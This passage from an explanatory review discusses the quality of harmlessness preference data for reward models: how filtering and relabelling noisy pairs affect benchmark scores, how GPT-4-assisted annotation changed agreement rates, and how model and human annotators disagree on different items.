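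The cleaning also removes 31% of the harmlessness pairs. Some of these contain two harmful responses of very different severity, and a developer who discards them loses that comparison. The cleaning could discard or reverse a correct label about a harm that the reward models haven't learned to recognise.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* shows that filtering can help on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data, and models used those human labels to filter the rest. In an earlier version, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting model, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily.

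The researchers also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added the pairs to the training set. Their largest model's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If the discarded pairs had all been ties, reversing their labels should have made no difference, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

For harm, the results depend on the benchmark. On one harmlessness test, the model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 82.8%, compared with 56.8% for the company's earlier model of the same size. On a separate safety test, the new model scored 96.7% and the earlier one 93.3%, but an older, larger model had already reached 96.9%. The new model's training data was far larger as well as cleaner, so these scores don't show how much the filtering contributed.

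### AI annotators

Models can suggest labels to human annotators, check the annotators' labels, or replace the annotators. PKU-SafeRLHF used the first two methods. For each response, GPT-4 recommended a label with an explanation, and an annotator made the final decision. GPT-4 later inspected 20% of the labels and sent back any batch in which fewer than 80% passed. People then inspected a further sample.

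This was partly because human inspection had been hard to scale in the earlier BeaverTails project. Inspectors checked about 10% of the labels and became the main bottleneck. The project couldn't easily add more of them because each new inspector needed frequent discussions with the researchers.

Ji and colleagues write that joint annotation made the labels much more consistent. They report agreement of 82.3% between crowdworkers and GPT-4, 85.1% between crowdworkers and the human inspectors, and 88.2% between the project manager and the researchers. BeaverTails crowdworkers had agreed with each other on 81.7% of safe/unsafe labels without help from GPT-4, so the improvement looks modest. The figures also don't compare the same groups.

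Some of the agreement may also come from the suggestions. Suppose two annotators working alone would agree with each other on 61% of harmlessness comparisons, and each would agree with GPT-4 on 61% too. If each independently accepts GPT-4's suggestion without thinking on a random half of the pairs, their agreement rises to 71%. If GPT-4 is no more accurate than they are, their labels haven't improved, and they are less useful for voting because the annotators now share GPT-4's mistakes.

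This could also partly explain why, in Buyl and colleagues' comparison, the PKU-SafeRLHF labels contradicted GPT-4o's clear verdicts half as often as Anthropic's did. Annotators who had read GPT-4's advice would probably agree more with a closely related model.

If models replace human annotators, the choice of model affects which responses are labelled harmful. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy*, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen models labelled BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons, and their labels conflicted on 10 to 20% of them. Even models from the same family conflicted. If each response has a right label, one model must be wrong whenever two conflict, so two models that conflict on 20% of responses have an average error rate of at least 10%. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because both models can make the same mistake. All five models are now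 old or small, and current ones might conflict less.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models agreed with each other more than with people. They inferred the preferences of eight small models from how predictable the two responses were to each model. Most of the model pairs they compared had a weighted kappa above 0.8, about twice the kappa among the students, but the models' agreement with the students was moderate. Several of these pairs were a model and its own fine-tuned version, which makes the high agreement less surprising.

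The models and the students also disagreed about different items, with an overlap below 7%. This casts doubt on Yeh and colleagues' suggestion to save money by assigning extra annotators to the pairs on which reward models disagree. If models and people find different pairs difficult, the extra labels will often go to pairs that people don't find difficult. Yeh and colleagues also suggest having annotators recheck any label that every reward model rejects, which fits the mistakes they found and would affect only about 7% of Anthropic's pairs.

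Liu and colleagues found that filtering preference pairs with a group of language models, without human involvement, raised a reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for human curation in the same experiment. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled added 0.9 points. The models could then apply those human judgements to millions of pairs that people didn't have time to read.
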